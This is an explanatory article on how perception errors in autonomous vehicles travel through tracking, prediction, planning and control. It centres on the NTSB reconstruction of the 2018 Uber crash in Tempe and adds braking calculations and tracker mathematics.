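# How perception errors propagate into the actions of embodied AI agents

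## How does a machine get from sensor readings to movement?

An embodied AI agent is a machine, such as a self-driving car or warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves. These machines depend on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of what is around them. That description is sometimes wrong, but it becomes dangerous only when the rest of the system steers or fails to brake because of it.

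Much of the public knowledge about how this happens comes from a few road crashes that investigators, especially the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), have reconstructed in detail. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In February and March 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total.

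Engineers usually build a driving system as a chain of separate programs. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones as perception, prediction, planning and control. Each program uses the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect braking and steering.

### What the sensors measure

Cameras record colour and texture, so they are used to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A reflection from a person 30 metres away comes back after about 200 billionths of a second, and many such timings are combined into a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the surfaces around the car. Radar does the same with radio waves. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that radar measures speed as well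 as distance and works well in bad weather.

Vehicles carry different sets of sensors. The Uber test vehicle had one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and 11 cameras, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wide one reaching 65 metres. The Fords had five radars and a forward-facing camera system, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away.

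Sensor fusion combines these streams into one account of the surroundings. Waymo (2021) describes the aim as greater confidence, with lidar supplying depth and shape and the camera supplying visual detail. Designers also have to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Uber's software ranked some sensors above others and favoured the most recent observation. In the Fords, radar alone could trigger a collision warning if the object ahead was moving, but automatic braking required high confidence from radar and camera together. Adding a sensor can therefore make a car slower to act if the designers require both sensors to agree.

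### One pedestrian, from kerb to brake

Suppose a person steps off a kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Most companies keep their driving software private, but the developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, publish its design, so readers can trace how the system would handle the person at each step.

The first step is detection. Some of the lidar's light bounces off the person, and the camera image shows their outline. A neural network uses this data to place a box around the person in three-dimensional space. Usually the same network also classifies the person, meaning it chooses a category for them. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve categories, including pedestrian, bicycle, car, animal and "unknown". The system then passes on the object's position, its shape, the probability that it exists and a probability for its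 category, but not the pixels or most of the other detail. Kapse objects that a box and a label leave out the context of the scene. The message format in Autoware's *Perception* supports this objection, since it has no field for where the person is looking or for the bus they have just got off.

Tracking links detections from one moment to the next. The tracker gives the person an identity number and estimates their speed and direction from their stored past positions, called the tracking history. It also keeps track of the person when the detector briefly misses them. Later stages use a single estimate of position, speed and acceleration, each with a margin of error, instead of the individual detections. If tracking fails, as it can in a crowd, the system may give the same person a new number and treat them as someone who has just arrived.

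Path prediction estimates where the person will go next, and the estimate depends heavily on the category assigned to them. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* documents an older version of the module in which cars and buses are predicted to follow the lanes on the map. That version predicts that people will move in a straight line at constant speed, and adds a path to the far side of a crosswalk if a person walks towards it or stops near it. The output is a set of possible paths, each with a confidence value. The set leaves out any movement the rules do not cover, such as the person turning back for a dropped bag.

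Uncertainty about an object's category is often lost at this point too. According to Shah and colleagues, most prediction programs ignore uncertainty from earlier steps, so a probable pedestrian and a near-certain one are treated the same. They paired one planner with two almost identical predictors, only one of which could use category probabilities. In a scenario they illustrate, the car with that predictor kept smoothly to its lane, while the other swerved hard to avoid badly estimated paths. This result is suggestive at best, because the traffic data behind their driving tests included no uncertainty about categories, so the predictor could not benefit from its ability to use it.

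Next, the planner computes a motion plan, the path and speed for the car to follow over the next few seconds. In Autoware, the plan usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. That makes about a hundred points, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. If the person's predicted path crosses the car's, the plan ends in a stop. The plan doesn't include the person, so the control program receives the points to follow but not the reason for them.

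Control turns the plan into movement. It calculates a target steering angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter for the particular car then converts these targets into pedal and steering commands, as Autoware's *Control component design* explains. To stop within the 30 metres, the car needs a steady deceleration of about 1.7 metres per second squared, which would feel mild to passengers.

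Some sensor data can reach the planner without passing through the list of recognised objects. Autoware's perception also gives the planner the laser points that do not belong to the ground and a map of blind spots from which someone could emerge. The planner can use those points for an emergency stop without classifying them, so a car with this second channel can brake for something it has failed to recognise.

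Researchers disagree about how serious the chain's drawbacks are. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the connections between the steps brittle, because the planner may receive delayed or simplified summaries that lack the detail in the sensor data. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) makes a similar criticism, but acknowledges that with separate modules, engineers can upgrade one without rebuilding the rest and can tell more easily which one caused an error. That second advantage helps crash investigators. The NTSB could work out what Uber's software had done because the vehicle had recorded the category, the predicted path and the planned action separately.

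Some machines do not have these steps. A vision-language-action model is one neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. Given camera frames and the words "turn left at the junction", it produces steering and speed values, or a series of future positions, without first passing a list of labelled objects to a separate planner, so an investigator may find no "pedestrian" label to look up. Such models are a type of "end-to-end" system, a name that Guan and colleagues warn is misleading. Many end-to-end systems still form internal representations of objects and maps, but their developers train the whole system around the final driving behaviour. Other designs keep some of the separate steps. Autoware, for example, now offers a learned planner that takes tracked objects as input and replaces only the later, rule-based part of the chain.

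### The kinds of perception error

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) divides perception errors into two basic classes, misdetection and measurement noise. Crash investigators need to distinguish more types of error, because misclassifying an object and detecting it late change the vehicle's movement in different ways.

If the detector misses the person altogether, the object list has no entry for them. The planner plans a path as if the road were empty and the car holds its speed, unless a second channel, such as the raw obstacle points, detects them.

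A false detection can make a car stop unnecessarily. Autoware's *Crosswalk*, the documentation for the module that yields to people at crossings, describes how perception can mistake a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which makes the car stop suddenly. Developers can switch on an option that makes the car ignore newly appeared, stationary objects at crossings with traffic lights, but the car will then also ignore a real person there who has just come into view and is standing still.

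Misclassification, the assignment of a detected object to the wrong category, can prevent the planner from applying rules that protect a person. Depending on its settings, the crosswalk module handles pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects. It does not handle cars, so it plans no stop for a person mislabeled as one, though another part of the planner may still react once the person is in the vehicle's path.

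Errors in position or speed distort the estimate of when a person will reach the car's path. The crosswalk module compares the time the car needs to reach the meeting point with the time the person needs. For example, a car may be three seconds from that point while a person 12 metres from it runs towards it at 4 metres per second. The person also needs three seconds, so the car should stop. If the tracker estimates their speed at 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace, they appear to need eight. With the documentation's example margin of four seconds, the module calculates that the car will pass safely first and plans no stop. A better estimate a moment later can make the module plan a stop after all, but the car then has less distance in which to brake.

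Late detection worsens the outcome even when every item in the record is correct. The deceleration needed to stop is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and first detects the pedestrian at 10 metres instead of 30, it must brake at 5 metres per second squared instead of 1.7. Autoware has an optional setting that cancels the stop when the required braking exceeds a limit.

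### Who is meant to catch the error

Regulators and engineers classify driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the standards body SAE International. The most important division for perception errors is between Levels 2 and 3.

Level 2, or partial, driving automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system even in its hands-free mode, so the driver has to notice both hazards and failures of the automation. A camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking.

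An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped district or good weather. Within those conditions it must cope with its own errors, although at Level 3 a person must be available to take over when the system prompts them. Waymo's cars carry passengers with no human driver, and Waymo (2026) reports that they have driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles.

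Test vehicles don't fit neatly into these levels. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its software was unfinished, so the company instructed the operator to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. In an emergency, the operator was the main safeguard, much as the driver is in a Level 2 car.

### Who investigates, and what their reports can show

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. After the BlueCruise crashes, it had to ask the vehicle regulator to require better driver monitoring and ask Ford to improve its own monitoring system. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

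Its reports are the most detailed public accounts of how a perception error unfolded, with timelines in tenths of a second, but they depend on what the machine stored and what the company handed over. The Fords' recorders did not log whether the cruise control's speed-limit function was switched on, so the investigators could not determine that from the data. Readers also cannot tell from a few crashes how often the same kind of error causes no harm. The probable-cause statement needs to be read together with the findings. In the Tempe case, the statement cites the operator's failure to watch the road, while the software's failure to classify the pedestrian correctly appears among the findings.

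The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator that sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. It has legal force that the NTSB lacks. Its defect investigations can draw on many incidents to determine whether a group of vehicles shares a dangerous fault. A recall notice can establish what the manufacturer must fix in every affected car, but it seldom reconstructs a single crash step by step. NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies, but the NTSB judged in 2026 that this data on partial automation was probably incomplete.

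Companies also commission reports on themselves. After the Tempe crash, Uber paid for an external review that recommended unannounced checks on vehicle operators and a formal safety management system, and the company changed its organisation largely as a result. Cruise hired outside lawyers and engineers after its own crash. Such reviewers can get access to internal messages, staff and engineering data that outsiders may never obtain, so their reports are valuable for learning what people inside the company knew and did. But the client sets the questions and usually decides how much to publish, so the absence of a problem from the report is weak evidence that it didn't exist.

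## What happened in the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a test vehicle was travelling north along Mill Avenue in Tempe. It was in the right-hand lane, on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and its automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the road from left to right, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) further on. The car hit her at 39 mph and carried her 75 feet (23 metres), and she died at the scene.

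The car's sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for it to stop, but the software then failed to handle the detection correctly. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the system reported no sensor failures during the trip. She becomes visible in the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact, but darkness doesn't explain much of the failure because radar and lidar do not depend on street lighting.

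### The timeline

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from data Uber supplied, including a playback of the sensor output. The table uses figures from the final report. "Other" is the software's category for unknown objects, and "static" means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
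| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Detected her for the first time and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Treated her as a new object with no history or known speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Changed the category and had no history to use |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car | Kept the category and used the short history since 4.2 seconds |
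| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switched between static and the left lane | Lost the history at each switch; at 3.6 seconds, planned to slow for a right turn |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Changed the category and had no history to use |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | Kept the category and used the new history |
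| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her, to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Found that it could no longer steer around her; began action suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Ended action suppression, planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |
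| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged when the operator took the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Classification flickering, in which software repeatedly changes an object's category, went on for most of the approach. The software changed the woman's category five times, not counting several more switches between "vehicle" and "other" from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before the crash, and never classified her as a "pedestrian".

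The software lost some information about the pedestrian even before it began switching between classifications of her. The radar estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed.

The speeds in the table fall to 40.5 mph because the car was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to the pedestrian. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the car planned another slowdown, but because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether it had started before the operator took the wheel.

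At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to avoid her by passing on the right, but she was walking from left to right, toward that side. The plan fit the software's prediction that she would stay still, and it lasted only 0.3 seconds.

Accounts that follow the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 give different numbers. According to that report, the sensors registered the woman about 6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, and the system recognised the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. Emergency braking was disabled whenever the computer was driving, and the system did not alert the operator. The final report describes a car that could brake fairly hard in some emergencies and could sound an alert, though in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

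### The rules between detection and braking

Apart from the misclassification, the software largely behaved as Uber had designed it to. The wrong categories led to a failure to brake because of several design rules.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal, the movement typical of its category. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. Each time the category changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. With only one position left, it could not tell which way the woman was moving. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024) attributes the wrong predictions to this loss of information.

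The timeline suggests that the lost tracking history was not the only reason for the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept one category long enough to build up a fraction of a second of history. It still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, because its default prediction for vehicles and bicycles there was that they would follow the traffic. The short history did not outweigh that default, though a full one might have.

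The software assigned no goal to objects in the category "other". It treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, each time the software switched the woman's classification to "other", it therefore treated her as a stationary object in a different lane, which the car could drive past, even though she was halfway across the road.

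Even if the software had correctly classified the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross by extending their observed movement, but only if it had continuously detected them and classified them as pedestrians. Uber already knew that people crossed this way. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they encountered such crossings, and their training covered them.

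It is still unclear why the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical document behind much of the final report, attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' own description of the software, in which a crosswalk affected the goal assigned to a pedestrian but not how an object was classified. In its final analysis, the NTSB said only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. A person walking beside a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist, which may have contributed, but the investigators did not establish a cause.

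Separate rules governed the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or by exceeding a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 5 metres per second cubed. The jerk limit kept the braking from building up suddenly.

When the system detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, a delay called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

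The system did not alert the operator, its main safeguard, when action suppression began. Uber expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent. She had been looking down and did not look back at the road until about one second before impact.

After the pause, if the system could still prevent the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without using the full permitted braking to make the collision less severe.

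These rules almost always prevented the car from braking hard for someone who stayed in its path. An emergency required more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. The car could brake hard after the pause only if the danger had eased, for example because a vehicle ahead had sped up. In Tempe, the car covered almost 19 metres during the pause and had about 3.5 metres left when it ended.

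The NTSB accepted that a brief hold on a planned manoeuvre can be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticised the hold for removing protection without adequately replacing it, particularly because the system also would not brake for an unavoidable collision.

### Could the car have stopped?

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of when the car had to start braking. At 44.8 mph it was covering 20.0 metres every second. Under the jerk limit, its deceleration could grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7. While the braking built up, the car would have travelled

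20.0 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.7 metres

and slowed to

20.0 − (5 × 1.4²) ÷ 2 = 15.1 metres per second.

Stopping from that speed at a steady 7 metres per second squared takes another

15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres.

The car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. It covered that distance in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so it had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and it did not recognise an emergency for another 0.9 seconds. Because of this wrong prediction, the car could no longer stop within the limits by the time action suppression began.

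At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared.

This was more than Uber's software allowed but less than the car was capable of. Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9.0 metres per second squared, on that stretch of road. The next table compares what different kinds of braking could have achieved from this moment.

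| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | The car stops about 1.6 metres short |

Removing action suppression alone would have done little. The system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so its rules would still have led only to an alert and a gradual slowdown, though a second earlier. If Uber had also allowed braking to soften an impact but kept the jerk limit, the car would have hit the woman before its braking reached the permitted maximum. Slowing the car substantially would have required changing the jerk limit too. At 17 mph, the car would have had about a fifth of the kinetic energy it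 had at 39 mph.

These idealised calculations assume that the brakes respond immediately and deliver exactly the commanded deceleration, and that the car's speed changed evenly between the recorded values. The timeline gives most times only to a tenth of a second, and the car moved almost 2 metres in that time. That distance is larger than the margin in the 0.92 g case, so the calculations support at most the conclusion that full braking could just have stopped the car.

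The calculations also treat the woman as stationary, although she was walking. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached the point of impact about 0.4 seconds later. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have walked about 0.6 metres further in that time. The damage to the car's front was slightly towards the passenger side, which she was walking towards, so even a short delay might have changed whether or how the car hit her.

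The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, which is the time the car would take to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g. The car would cover only about 21 metres in that time because it would be slowing throughout, so full braking could begin less than 2.1 seconds before impact and still stop the car in time.

### The Volvo safety systems that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that could detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an imminent crash, and then brake by itself. But it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control.

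Volvo and Uber considered City Safety incompatible with Uber's driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems called for braking. The NTSB acknowledged these difficulties but found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. For instance, City Safety could brake to soften a collision, but Uber's system would not brake hard for that purpose.

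Volvo later ran a simulation to estimate what City Safety would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, the system detected from 50 metres away that she was on a collision course. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

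The braking in this simulation is physically plausible. The car was about 26 metres away 1.4 seconds before impact, and slowing to 10 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared, well within what the road surface allowed. The assumptions about perception are more doubtful, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The simulation also assumes that City Safety would have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle at night, which is an important part of what is uncertain.

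The results are also hard to reconcile with the capabilities that the NTSB lists for City Safety. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The test vehicle was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so it would have had to slow by more than 33 mph to hit the woman at under 10 mph. The NTSB did not explain the discrepancy.

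Physical tests provide better evidence because real sensors have to detect the target. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. That car avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), somewhat slower than the test vehicle was travelling in Tempe.

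The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that Volvo's system, City Safety, was in hindsight better able to detect a pedestrian that night. But Uber's sensors detected the woman at about twice the distance at which City Safety recognised her in the simulation. City Safety's advantage was probably that it would have classified her as someone on a collision course and braked for her.

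### What Uber changed, and its replay of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and reviewed its procedures. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company's internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent. When Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, about nine months after the crash, City Safety's warning and braking functions stayed on while the computer was driving. To solve the problems that had kept City Safety off, Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.

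Uber also changed most of the rules that had contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the category changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The company first shortened action suppression, then removed it. The car could brake in an emergency even if braking would only reduce the force of the impact.

Raising the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed let braking build up four times as fast. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 metres per second squared, this change alone would let a car travelling at 44.8 mph stop in about 32 metres instead of 42. Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. At 25 mph, the car could stop in about 11 metres under the new limits.

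Uber had used action suppression to deal with false alarms, so removing it could have brought them back. Uber reported no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking, but it was then testing only at up to 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. These tests are limited evidence of how the software would behave at the speed of the Tempe crash, when the car has to react to objects much further away.

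At the NTSB's request, Uber ran a simulation using the crash data and a September 2018 version of the software to estimate how the changes would have affected the crash. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. In the simulation, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash. From that distance, a moderate deceleration of about 2.6 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop the car.

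If Uber's account of the replay is accurate, the sensor data contained enough information for better software to act on. The replay is only weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself, on a single crash that its engineers already knew in detail. The September version also included other changes, so we can't tell from the result which changes mattered.

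The replay also left the new rule on tracking history largely untested. According to Uber, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian early on, so the result does not show how well it would have predicted her path if her category had kept changing. A more informative test would have replaced the new software's classifications with the original sequence and checked whether it still predicted her path.

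### What the NTSB identified as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

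The investigators also listed two contributing factors outside the company: insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department, and the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment, but the NTSB could not determine whether she failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

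The NTSB emphasized the operator and the company because it expected a test vehicle's unfinished software to make mistakes, including misidentifying objects, and held that the danger depended on the safeguards. In that view, the misclassification was foreseeable, and Uber's failure was to leave one distracted person as almost the only protection against it.

According to Ryan, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash, and the company settled the family's civil case.

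## Why does a changing label spoil the prediction of where an object will go?

Uber's software lost the Tempe pedestrian's tracking history each time it changed her category, and other systems have the same weakness. Many trackers use an object's category, or label, to decide which earlier detections belong to it. A changed label can therefore make the tracker lose the object's history at the same moment as it changes the object's expected path.

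### How a tracker follows an object

For each frame, meaning one camera image or one lidar sweep, most trackers calculate where each known object should be, then match the new detections to those expected positions. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, gives every possible pair of detection and tracked object a mismatch score. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the score rises with differences in position, direction, size and number of laser points. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score.

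The label often limits which detections the software may match to which tracked objects. By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* lets pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles match one another, and likewise cars, trucks, buses and trailers, but unknown objects can match only other unknown objects. The switches in Tempe between vehicle, "other" and bicycle would probably have broken the track under these settings too. Autoware also estimates the speed of unknown objects but by default doesn't pass it on to later stages, which is similar to how Uber treated "other" objects as stationary.

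Once the tracker has matched a detection to a track, it combines the two, usually with a Kalman filter. This method weighs a prediction against a measurement according to how uncertain each one is. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, describe each object with ten numbers: three each for position, size and velocity, and one for heading. If x is this list and P is its uncertainty, the prediction step is

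x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F moves the position forward by velocity multiplied by time and leaves the other numbers unchanged. Q adds uncertainty because the object may have turned or changed speed. When a detection z arrives, the update step is

K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

H picks out the quantities the detector measures, R is the detector's uncertainty, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. K, the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection. For a single quantity, K is P⁻ ÷ (P⁻ + R).

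Suppose a tracker puts a person at 5.00 metres, moving at 1.4 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it predicts 5.14 metres, but the detector measures 5.20. If the detector's variance (the square of its typical error) is three times that of the prediction, K is one quarter and the new position estimate is 5.155 metres. The filter also raises its speed estimate slightly, because someone ahead of the predicted position has probably walked faster than estimated. The speed estimate improves this way over many frames, and a new track has to start that process again.

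The last step of the cycle handles detections and tracks that did not match. In the tracker that Osterburg and colleagues used, an unmatched detection starts a new track if its score is high enough. An unmatched track loses score with each frame, and the software deletes it after a fixed number of misses. Some systems also hold back a new track until the detector has found the object several times. *Albireo* (2026) describes how this delay can turn one missed frame into a longer gap, because the tracker drops the object, finds it again and then leaves it out of the output for several frames while it confirms the new track.

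Labels affect the filter's settings too. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, while steering limits how a car can move, so Osterburg and colleagues gave each category its own Q and R. Their best version made 190 identity switches (cases where an object's track receives the wrong identity number), compared with 235 for an earlier tracker that they reran. They tuned and tested it on the same data, so the gain may be smaller on other data. They also found that the true errors of standard filters were much larger than P implied, and their own version still had this problem. A planner that uses P to set how much room to leave could therefore pass too close to an object.

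### A person crossing at walking pace

An example can separate the prediction error caused by lost history from the error caused by the label itself. A person walks straight across a road at 1.4 metres per second and is now 2 metres from the edge of the car's path. In two seconds they will have moved 2.8 metres and will be 0.8 metres inside that path. The detector locates them ten times a second with a typical position error of 10 centimetres, and the errors in different frames are independent.

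The tracker estimates speed by fitting a straight line through the positions it has stored. A Kalman filter gives the same answer if it starts with no knowledge of the speed and assumes that the speed never changes. With n detections, the typical error in the speed is

(0.1 m ÷ 0.1 s) × √(12 ÷ (n(n² − 1)))

This error is 0.04 metres per second with 20 detections, 0.7 with three, and 1.4 with two, which equals the person's walking speed. If the software erases the history every 0.3 seconds, it never has more than three detections to use.

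| What the software does | Detections available | Predicted movement towards the car's path in 2 seconds | Typical error in that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the history | 20 | 2.8 m on average | 0.12 m |
| Erases it every 0.3 s: first detection | 1 | None, if it treats a new object as stationary | 2.8 m, always too short |
| Erases it every 0.3 s: second detection | 2 | 2.8 m on average | 2.9 m |
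| Erases it every 0.3 s: third detection | 3 | 2.8 m on average | 1.5 m |
| Assumes from the label that the object follows the lane | Any number | None | 2.8 m, always too short |

With the full history, the software almost always predicts that the person will enter the car's path. With three detections, about three in ten predictions stop short of the path, and with two detections, about four in ten do. The first prediction after each reset always stops short. To avoid braking for false alarms, a planner might wait for three predictions in a row that put the person in the car's path. Such a planner would never react to this person, because every third prediction has them standing still.

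A label that fixes the predicted direction of travel causes an error that more detections cannot remove. If the software classifies the person as a cyclist following the lane and assumes all their measured speed is along the road, the predicted position is 2.8 metres too far along the road and 2.8 metres short across it. The prediction is then 4 metres from where the person will be. Uber's software made a similar error whenever it predicted that the woman in Tempe would follow the next lane.

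Some software sets an object's motion directly from its label. The detector in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) always treats traffic cones and barriers as stationary. If a parked car's movement doesn't show which way it faces, the detector assumes it faces the direction of traffic on its side of the road. Both assumptions are usually right, but if such a system mislabelled a walking person as a cone, it would assign that person a speed of zero.

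### How often detections change

Standard accuracy scores are calculated separately for each frame, so they can miss flickering. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a Stability Index that compares detections of the same object in consecutive frames. It combines changes in confidence, position, size and heading into a score with a maximum of 100%. All 11 detectors tested on Waymo driving data were less stable for pedestrians than for vehicles. CenterPoint, a widely used detector, scored 80.52 for vehicles and 68.40 for pedestrians.

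Wang and colleagues report no evident correlation between accuracy and stability, but in their own table the accuracy and stability scores for vehicles have a correlation of about 0.83 across the 11 detectors. Still, developers cannot assume that a more accurate detector is also more stable. The detector with the highest vehicle accuracy, which used cameras as well as lidar, was less stable than several slightly less accurate ones. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about software that draws road maps as the vehicle drives, and treats accuracy and stability as independent.

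More recent measurements vary widely because they count different things. Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, studied drone video in which software labels every pixel as, for example, road or building. In one scene, between 15.7% and 29.5% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method. Some of these changes occur because the drone moves, so the same pixel shows a different place. For one method, correcting for that movement reduced the average over five scenes only from 30.25% to 26.24%.

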